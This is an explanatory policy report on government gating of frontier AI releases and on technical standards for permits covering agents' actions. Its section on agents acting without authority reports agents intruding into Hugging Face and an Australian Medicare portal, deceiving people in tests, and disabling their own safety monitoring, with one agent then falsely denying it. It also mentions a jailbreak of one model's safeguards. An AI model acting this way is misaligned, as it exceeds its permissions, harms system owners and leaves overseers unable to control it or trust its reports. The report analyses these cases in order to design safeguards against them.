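The disclaimer means only that this part of the order creates no licensing power. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to require licences for exports.

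Companies also had reasons to take part in the voluntary scheme. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in a memo from the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, that the order sets no penalty for staying out. But a company that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or to become a trusted partner.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

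Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

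Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

The Commerce Department then turned to export law in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models that night. Its older models stayed available.

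The rule about foreigners therefore stopped Americans too, because the enforcement point could not tell which users were foreign. Signed attestations of citizenship or residence could have solved this for people who log in directly. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many businesses reach a model through their own software. An internal tool or an agent may pass on requests from employees in several countries, so each of those systems would also have to check who was asking.

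Customers abroad lost access because of a decision their governments had no part in. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called this power to cut off access a "kill switch".

### An export licence used as a release permit

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Lawfare explains that the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Just Security, officials have used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

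Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis, but says a worldwide rule for every foreign person is unprecedented.

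Lawyers mainly disagree about whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user receives answers to prompts but never the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks that power now.

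Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access gradually gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a very large number of Fable's answers. The essay finds this weak because engineers can also sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States doesn't cover finished programs. Lawfare is more favourable to the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

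A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have to settle that question in another case.

The letter also did not go through a check that ordinary export licences receive. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to approve "is informed" letters, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The government could therefore impose the licence requirement more easily than it could have granted a licence.

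### The evidence against Fable 5

According to Anthropic's June statement, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other laboratories could repeat the comparison.

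A lawmaker asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call, saying that the government had made its own assessment of the risks and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers and licensing officials seem to have reached different conclusions about the same product, unless the officials were worried about something other than the safeguards.

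The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could take a few weeks. This is a better argument for a temporary hold than the Amazon report, because it doesn't depend on how serious one weakness was. If a model can find unknown software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, even a short delay gives defenders time. But the argument applies mainly to Mythos 5, which few people could use anyway. It applies to Fable 5 only if attackers could get past the safeguards and reach the abilities underneath.

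Requiring a release permit might not have stopped the launch of Fable 5. Beforehand, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic test the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. An issuer with those results would probably have approved the model. Like the Commerce Department, it would then have had to decide what kind of later discovery justifies withdrawing a permit.

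To answer that question, the issuer would have to know how much a weakness adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft scoring system that measures this first. The system also scores how many kinds of attack the weakness makes possible, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the method. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure.

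### The terms of return

In a second letter on 26 June, the department restored access to Mythos 5 for listed organisations and their foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Sobhan reports three conditions from the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

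In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

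The published terms cover Anthropic's conduct, but they do not mention users' nationality, the subject of the licence rule, or whether the government had finished strengthening its systems. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it remained unclear how the company had dealt with access by foreigners. The terms support the view that officials wanted to stop the whole release and used the rule on foreigners because it was available.

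Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it wrongly flags more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the company raised c for one technique and f for everyday work, and published a figure only for c.

### GPT-5.6 and the request that was not an order

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance. On 26 June, OpenAI began a preview for a group that *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at around 20 organisations. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the norm, arguing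 that it keeps new tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public launch for 9 July, after what a source described to Axios as a green light from the government. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

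The official was formally right, since no law required OpenAI to wait. But under the definition used for other permits, a request becomes a gate when the applicant cannot safely proceed without approval, and OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models for refusing a similar request. Kessler made the connection himself at the July hearing, when a lawmaker asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models that did not follow the order's pathway.

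The earlier gate disrupted users less. Businesses waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, but none had products built on it that suddenly stopped working, as some did with Fable 5.

### The voluntary framework since August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It did not release the text. Three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

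*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) collected what participants and other news outlets had disclosed about the framework. It reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, though Nolan's source said it defines neither criterion clearly. A developer submits a model that is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration review it for up to 30 days. The model meanwhile stays in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on use by the company's own staff. Those limits would cover what a company does with a model before releasing it, which many earlier proposals ignore.

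Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework, even though they need a release permit more than closed models do. The government could take Fable 5 offline after three days because Anthropic controlled every copy. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a gate can only work before release. However, the best-known open models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them to American officials.

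Smaller developers worry about the opposite effect, that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right asked for the framework's publication in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that it was still secret on 10 September. Officials have also told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carry out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

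At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised internal controls and independent audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also lists oversight by company boards. Duball describes the commitment as self-regulation, so companies still do not formally need anyone's approval before a release. Members of Congress have proposed binding alternatives.

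### Licensing without published criteria

Critics who disagree about licensing made much the same complaint about the June decision on Fable. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. But it calls the decision the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

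The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI. Writing for the institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) nevertheless considers the current practice worse than such an agency in some respects. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a licensing system set up by Congress would give reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private, and the public learned of the alleged weakness from the press. A later Cato Institute commentary (2026) makes the same objection to the August framework, whose criteria outsiders cannot examine.

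Anthropic's position is close to Transformer's. The company supports a power to block unsafe releases if a law makes the process transparent, fair and clear. Adam Thierer of R Street, who opposes permits for most technology, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than the previous administration's policies.

The administration's best argument is speed, because a published rule takes months and a model that helps attackers could do damage in days. Secrecy also has some value, because a published test of hacking ability would reveal what the government can detect and might help developers train models to score just below the threshold. Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

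An authority that has to move quickly can act before giving its reasons, but it should give them afterwards. EU police may start an urgent facial recognition search without permission if they request permission within 24 hours. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department could have suspended Fable 5 on a Friday evening, but would have had to defend its evidence before an independent body the following week. The department could have shown that body classified material without publishing it.

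Nobody can tell from this episode whether the shutdown prevented an attack. If no one misused Fable 5 in the 18 days it was offline, that could be because the licence rule worked or because the weakness was harmless. The government's motives are also hard to separate, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after an earlier dispute. GPT-5.6 is only a rough comparison, because OpenAI agreed to wait and we don't know what officials would have done if it had refused.

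### Agents that acted without authority

In the other incidents of 2026, AI agents did things that nobody had permitted. Several happened during security tests. OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an account that Nolan summarises, the company's researchers later traced the events to early May, when agents struggling with assigned tasks began leaving notes for one another and then used them to divide up the work. A Meta model entered another company's systems and made unauthorised changes after a contractor accidentally gave it internet access.

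Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its July tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included setting up false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute said they came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the tests don't show how often the public versions would behave this way.

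The most serious case for a government was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

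On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence in trying to finish tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

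These cases cannot show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That would be about 1 in 53,000 tasks if its agents had carried out a million in the period, or about 1 in 53 million if they had carried out a billion. Neither figure would include cases that nobody noticed. The agents may have behaved worse in May and June, or staff may simply have looked harder at those months.

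### Which gates could have refused

A gate can refuse such acts only if it has the right fact when the agent makes its request.

| Act | Gate that could refuse it | What the gate would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A Meta model enters another company's systems | A block on network traffic leaving the test | Which systems belong to the test, and whether the block is working |
| Models under test deceive real people | A permit for each new account and outgoing message | Whether the recipient is part of the test |
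| An agent breaches the Medicare portal | A permit to enter any non-public system | Whether the system's owner has agreed |
| Agents weaken safety monitoring | A permit for any change that affects monitoring | Whether someone responsible for monitoring has approved that exact change |

Gates are simplest for tests, because the organiser knows in advance which systems are in scope and can refuse everything else. Even these gates can fail, as in the Meta case, where the model had internet access it was not supposed to have. So someone has to try to get out of the test environment before the agent starts work. The British institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

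In the Hugging Face case, several agents shared the work, which creates the same difficulty as a payment split among agents. A gate would have to identify which agents were pursuing the same goal and treat notes left in a shared place as part of what they were doing.

In the Medicare portal case, the agent lacked the owner's consent. The portal's own controls evidently let the agent in, so the gate would have had to be on OpenAI's side. That gate could have required a signed attestation of consent from the Australian authorities and refused access without one. But an agent doing web research may visit thousands of public pages whose owners never signed anything. The gate must therefore distinguish opening a public page from entering a protected area, and the two requests can look alike. One solution is to give each agent a list of sites for its task and hold requests to any other site. This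 would block some useful research, so it suits agents with narrow tasks better than general assistants.

A permit would also not have helped with the delay in informing the Australian government. To inform it sooner, OpenAI needed a log that it actually checked and a duty to report what it found.

The monitoring cases are better suited to a gate. Agents seldom have a good reason to change the systems that monitor them, so a company could send every such request to a person without creating many delays. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to fix whatever is slowing down a job, and the cause is a monitoring program. The engineer is an authorised user, but may have no authority over monitoring and may not know it is involved. A gate that checks only whether the user wanted the job fixed would let the agent change the monitoring program.

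A reviewing model could repeat the agent's mistake, as Claude Code's auto mode did when it wrongly assumed that users had consented. A fixed rule avoids this by refusing the change unless it comes with a signed approval from the monitoring team. The rule needs a complete list of the files, settings and accounts that monitoring depends on, because an agent could otherwise weaken monitoring by changing something with an unrelated name.

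The agent must also be unable to alter the gate or its log. One agent gave a false account of what it had done, so investigators need a record written by the system that carried out the change.

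## Technical standards a shared permit system would need

For most of the gates described so far, a single organisation owns the gate, runs the agent, writes the policy and issues the permit. In the Medicare case, the owner's consent would have come from another organisation. Before its gate could rely on that consent, OpenAI would have needed a trustworthy copy of the Australian authorities' public key, a shared understanding with them of what the consent allowed, and a way to find out if they withdrew it. Organisations that have never dealt with each other can rely on each other's consent only if they follow common standards.

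| What they must agree on | Question it answers | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is asking? | Standards exist for a company's own agents; work on consumers' agents is early |
| Delegated authority | Who allowed it to act, and within what limits? | Specifications for payments are in development |
| Action types and risk classes | What does it want to do, and does that need a permit? | No general list |
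| Permit format | What exactly did the issuer approve? | One company's draft |
| Policy language | Which rule led to the decision? | Several established languages |
| Log | Can an outsider check the record? | A published architecture, but no agreed format for permits |
| Revocation | Is the permit still valid? | Guidance for access tokens; little for permits |
| Conformity tests | Do two products treat a permit the same way? | Test cases from individual developers |

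### Identity and delegated authority

People often give agents their own password or access key, so the service can't tell the agent from the person. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US standards agency NIST, describes this as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. An access key also works for anyone who copies it, and companies often leave keys in settings files and logs.

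Better methods exist for identifying a company's own agents. The SPIFFE standard gives each program a name that other programs can verify cryptographically, and OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. These help a shop less with a stranger's agent, because the shop doesn't control how that agent got its identity. NIST says the work on tying agents' credentials to their users is at an early stage. Government agencies have a similar problem among themselves. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

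A permit system must show what an agent may do as well as verify its identity. Suppose Jane lets a travel agent spend up to $2,000, and it asks a second agent to book the hotel. The hotel needs proof that Jane authorised the first agent and that the second received no more authority than the first had. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can express detailed limits instead of a broad permission to "make payments". Transaction Tokens, which are still a draft, would pass such limits along a chain of agents.

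NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, support for open protocols, and research into how agents prove their identity. Separately, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is considering a demonstration of how existing identity standards apply to agents. It asked for comments in February through *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) and received more than 600 formal responses.

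Progress since then has been slow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a conference talk on 10 November, still described the project as "planned". On NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI), officials say that comments will help them draft a project description. The demonstration would cover agents in enterprise settings, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026). It would therefore probably help companies manage their own agents before it helped them judge anyone else's.

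### Signed mandates for purchases

Payment companies have gone furthest in expressing delegated authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a customer allows an agent to buy. Mastercard worked with Google on a compatible framework called Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, announced in April that it would draw on both to develop common specifications.

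Nawrocki (2026) explains in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the latest version of Google's protocol lets an agent buy while the customer is away, for example the moment concert tickets go on sale. Suppose the customer signs a mandate for two tickets at up to $150 each. If they cost $140 each, the agent can pay $280 immediately. If they cost $170, anyone who checks the mandate can refuse the payment without contacting the customer. But the signature alone would not stop the agent from buying a second pair from another seller. The bank that issued the card sees both payments, so it is the natural choice to keep track of purchases.

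The bank must therefore be able to see the mandate. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorised, information they don't routinely share today.

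None of these specifications is final. In *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the FIDO Alliance says it will evaluate and further develop the contributions from Google and Mastercard. The networks also have separate protocols. In *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, McConvey (2026) reported in September that the three companies were trying to make theirs work together.

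Payments are unusually easy to standardise because a purchase means much the same thing everywhere, its amount captures much of the risk, and a few networks already have rules for who bears the loss from fraud.

### A draft format for permits

A general permit needs a format that works for any action. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Christian Munoz works for Keel API, which has already built software for these records. The draft appeared in May and was revised in July. It builds on SCITT, which the IETF published in June as an architecture for signed statements and tamper-evident logs.

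The draft's "Permit" is a signed record of a decision, which can be allow, deny or challenge. It names the agent, the resource, the action, the policy and the policy's version. It also contains a fingerprint of the request, which the issuer's software computes in four steps:

1. Remove details that change with every attempt, such as timestamps and request numbers.
2. Remove passwords and access keys.
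3. Put the remaining fields in a fixed order and delete unnecessary spaces.
4. Apply SHA-256, a function that turns the result into a string of 64 characters.

As in Faramesh, a request that someone changes after approval no longer matches its permit.

The binding does not cover the removed fields or the address to which the request goes. An instruction to delete customer 12 would therefore have the same fingerprint whether it went to a test system or to the live one. In a companion draft, *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, Munoz (2026) suggests adding a signature over the whole request. Keel's software does not yet add this signature, and it leaves empty an optional field for the person on whose behalf the agent acts.

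After an approved action, the issuer must sign a second document, the closure record. It contains fingerprints of the request as sent, the tool's reply and the answer that reached the client, along with the time and outcome. An outsider can then compare the approved request with the one that was sent.

The July version explains that Keel's own software copies the fingerprint from the permit into the closure record instead of computing a new one from the sent request. A mismatch between the two fingerprints can therefore reveal that someone replaced one of the records, but not that the software sent something other than the approved request. In May, Munoz had described a mismatch as the typical sign that someone had changed a request after approval, which doesn't hold for this software. The software does compare the actual request with the approved one just before sending it, and refuses to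 send it if they differ, but this check leaves no separate signed record, so an outsider has to trust Keel's software. Some approved actions also never get a closure record.

The log has similar limits. Its entries form a chain, as in Salfeld-Nebgen's design, so readers can detect changes to old entries but not actions that nobody recorded. The operator could also show different versions to different readers, and the draft allows the issuer to be the operator. Keel has outside services timestamp a summary of the log at intervals, which makes a false version harder to maintain.

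Checking a long log can be slow, because confirming that a permit is in the chain means recomputing every entry between it and a signed checkpoint. For a million entries, that takes a million steps, whereas a tree-shaped log, like those that record website certificates, would need about 20 steps.

Like *AGENTCAP*, the draft requires a delegated permit to be no broader than the one it comes from. Software can easily check that a $1,000 limit is narrower than a $5,000 one, but comparing "up to $5,000 to approved suppliers" with "up to $1,000 to anyone" is harder because each allows something the other forbids. The draft therefore requires issuers to name the rules they use for such comparisons. Keel enforces more limits than its published rules cover, so outsiders can check only some of those limits.

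The draft has no official status as a standard. Anyone can submit such a document to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. The July version expires on 19 January 2027. The IETF's page for the May version lists it as an individual submission, with no group responsible for publishing it. Keel's software, the proposal's own implementation, does not yet produce the signature format that the draft requires. The draft is useful so far mainly because Munoz documents these gaps, which other designers will also have to close.

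### Why "allow" does not prove that execution depended on it

Suppose a log shows that a gate approved a transfer at 12:00 and that the bank made it at 12:01. The agent may have had its own access to the bank and ignored the gate, in which case the transfer would have happened even after a refusal. The approval affected the outcome only if the bank would not have made the transfer without it.

*From Intent to Execution Grant*, written by four employees of a security company in Chengdu, proposes rules for this last step. It separates three things that "permit" can cover. A release contract records the decision and its conditions but gives the agent no power to act. An execution grant gives the agent that power for one exact action, and the issuer may create it only from a valid "allow" contract. Redemption is the moment when the grant is used and the action happens.

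In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, each grant begins as issued and can change state only once, to consumed, expired or revoked. When an agent redeems a grant, the software checks that the action, evidence and policy versions are the same as at approval and that every condition still holds. Marking the grant as consumed and carrying out the action must count as a single step, so that nothing can change in between. If an official revokes the grant while the agent is redeeming it, whichever change comes first is final.

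The rules also separate a root policy from an organisation's own policy, which can add conditions to the root policy but cannot remove any. This would suit permits that cross organisations. For example, a regulator could require proof of a valid prescriber's licence, and a hospital could add a second signature but not drop the licence check. Under the rules, missing, expired or conflicting evidence never counts as proof.

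The accompanying software gave the expected result in 34 fixed test cases and 15 checks of grants and altered requests. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to redeem the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. These results are good evidence that the rules can work for a simulated transfer whose grants are held in one computer's memory. A real issuer and bank don't share memory, so the bank would have to keep its own record of the grant's state or have the issuer lock the grant while the bank made the payment.

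A drawback of this strictness is that any change to the policy cancels every unredeemed grant. If a company has 500 approved actions waiting and amends one rule about travel expenses, it must reassess all 500, including refunds that the rule doesn't affect.

Even these rules cannot prove that the action depended on the approval. The paper assumes that the agent has no other route to the tool. An outside inspector would have to look for spare keys and unprotected connections, or send the bank a harmless test request without a grant and see whether it refuses.

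### Revocation and conformity tests

Revoking a permit is harder between organisations because the issuer may not control the tool that checks it. Suppose an agent makes ten calls a second using a five-minute permit, and the issuer revokes the permit just after the agent starts. A tool that checks only the signature and expiry time would accept about 3,000 more calls. If notice of the revocation reached the tool within five seconds, the tool would accept at most about 50.

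Companies that answered a NIST request for comments asked for "machine-speed revocation" (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026). NIST's (2026) guidance on access tokens, finalised in September, already covers revoking tokens as well as issuing and checking them (Jadhav, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, 2026). The Shared Signals Framework gives organisations a common way to notify one another that someone's access has changed. Munoz explains how permits could use the framework, but Keel's software does not use it yet.

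The tool could instead check each permit with the issuer before acting. The issuer would then learn when and where every agent used its permits, and an outage at the issuer would stop all the agents. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, closed a similar lookup service in 2025, mainly because the lookups could reveal which sites people visited. Permits that expire very quickly avoid the lookup, but agents have to renew them constantly.

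Conformity tests show whether different products apply a standard in the same way. If one product writes an amount as 40 and another writes it as 40.0, the fingerprints may differ and a valid permit will fail. A product might also make the worse error of accepting a delegated permit that is broader than its parent. Munoz recommends that issuers publish test cases for both problems.

A developer that writes the tests for its own product can build the same misunderstandings into both. Payment cards have a stronger system, in which EMVCo recognises testing laboratories and publishes lists of approved products. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful when broad aims turn into defined requirements, common tests and evidence. Permits for AI actions would need a settled format before laboratories could test products against it.

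### The missing list of actions and risks

The least developed piece is a shared list of action types with a risk class for each. Policy languages such as Cedar, Rego and XACML can express the rule that refunds over $500 need approval, but they don't supply this list. The AuthZEN specification lets one organisation's software send an authorisation query to another's without knowing which policy language it uses, but both organisations must still define "refund" the same way. In Munoz's draft, the action is just a label, such as "loan.decision.assess". *From Intent to Execution Grant* requires a profile for each kind of action that names every field that could affect the result. Its accompanying software has one profile, for financial transfers.

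The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, has a small set of labels for describing tools, such as read-only or destructive. These labels are only hints, because the tool's provider supplies them and could lie.

Engineers could settle part of the list by agreeing on names, fields and facts such as whether anyone can undo an action, how much money it moves and whose data it reveals. Deciding which of these facts make a permit necessary is a policy choice, because it determines who bears the burden. Requiring a permit for every email to a new recipient would make small companies pay for the reviews, while requiring none would leave more of the harm with the people whose data leaks. A hospital and a games studio could describe "delete database" identically and still have good reasons to put it in different classes.

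In the prescribing example, "Schedule II" had the same meaning in the licence service and the gate because public authorities had already defined it. Those authorities can revise the schedules, and software only has to refer to them. There is no equivalent set of public definitions for AI actions.

A shared list of actions that need permits may be harder to settle than a standard for delegation, because the parties could agree on every technical detail and still disagree about which actions to include. Delegation is arguably less developed today, since a stranger's agent usually can't yet prove whose authority it has. But working groups are developing specifications for it, and companies with different views on risk could use the same method.

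A shared permit system may not need a complete list of actions to begin. Payments show that one sector can start with one action and one measure of its risk. Prescriptions, changes to internet domain names and bulk transfers of personal data might be good next candidates, because a limited number of institutions carry them out.

### Privacy and control of the registry

A shared log makes permits easier to check but creates a record of what people ask their agents to do. Logging fingerprints instead of the requests themselves doesn't always hide what was asked. Utah's prescription pilot, for example, covers 191 drugs in 30-, 60- or 90-day supplies, which makes 573 combinations. If a log contained a fingerprint of each renewal request, someone who knew the other details of a patient's request could compute all 573 fingerprints in less than a second and see which one was in the log.

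Munoz recommends adding a secret value before computing the fingerprint, which prevents such guessing. Auditors then also need the secret. If an organisation has to delete someone's data, it could destroy the secret, and nobody could then match the fingerprint left in the log to a guess. The names of agents and resources would still reveal patterns, such as a person's agent contacting an oncology clinic every week.

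Each organisation could instead keep its own log and publish only signed summaries, so that outsiders would notice if it changed old entries. This protects privacy better than a central log but makes it harder to detect a payment that someone splits among agents at twelve organisations. A reasonable compromise is to share running totals only for the few actions where splitting is dangerous, and keep the details at the institution that carries out the action, such as a bank.

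Someone also has to maintain a trusted registry of agents and issuers. Removal from a widely used registry, whether for a security failure, an error or a commercial dispute, could stop a company's agents everywhere at once. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever determines what agent software may do. Companies with a stake in the outcome already lead the standards work. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the FIDO Alliance's group on agent authentication, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its group on payments. Nawrocki notes that donating AP2 helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field.

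Having several registries would limit this power, but an agent that one of them refused could apply to the most lenient. Website certificates show how serious this can be. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar created a false certificate for Google, and browsers accepted it because they trusted every issuer on their lists equally. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and it went bankrupt within weeks. They could act quickly because they, rather than the issuers, decided which certificates to accept.

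Banks, pharmacies and domain registrars could each choose which permit issuers to trust for which AI actions, while common standards would let all of them read the permits. A pharmacy might accept a medical board's attestations about licences but not its permits for payments. Small institutions would probably copy the choices of large ones, so some power would remain concentrated. Someone would also still need to supervise the issuers.

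## Who would issue permits: the institutions proposed

Under most proposals for a public issuer, a regulator would give developers permits to train or release AI models, while companies would still decide which of their own agents' tool calls to allow. The proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model, what that party would have to prove first, and what would happen if nobody decided in time.

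### Licensing proposals before 2026

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies set out three tasks for governments: setting safety standards, finding out what developers are building, and enforcing the standards. A regulator could enforce them by fining developers that break them. Anderljung and colleagues also discussed the stricter option of requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop it.

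Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a procedure for applying this option to the largest projects. A developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Salvador expected several difficulties, including developers releasing models without approval and a lack of clear requirements for deciding when a model is ready. Most of the 2026 proposals leave a future agency to set those requirements.

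### A federal department with a veto

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching bill on 23 September 2026. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had rules in place. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

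The secretary of the department would decide what counts as "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would have to open their data centres and computer systems to the department. People who evade the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

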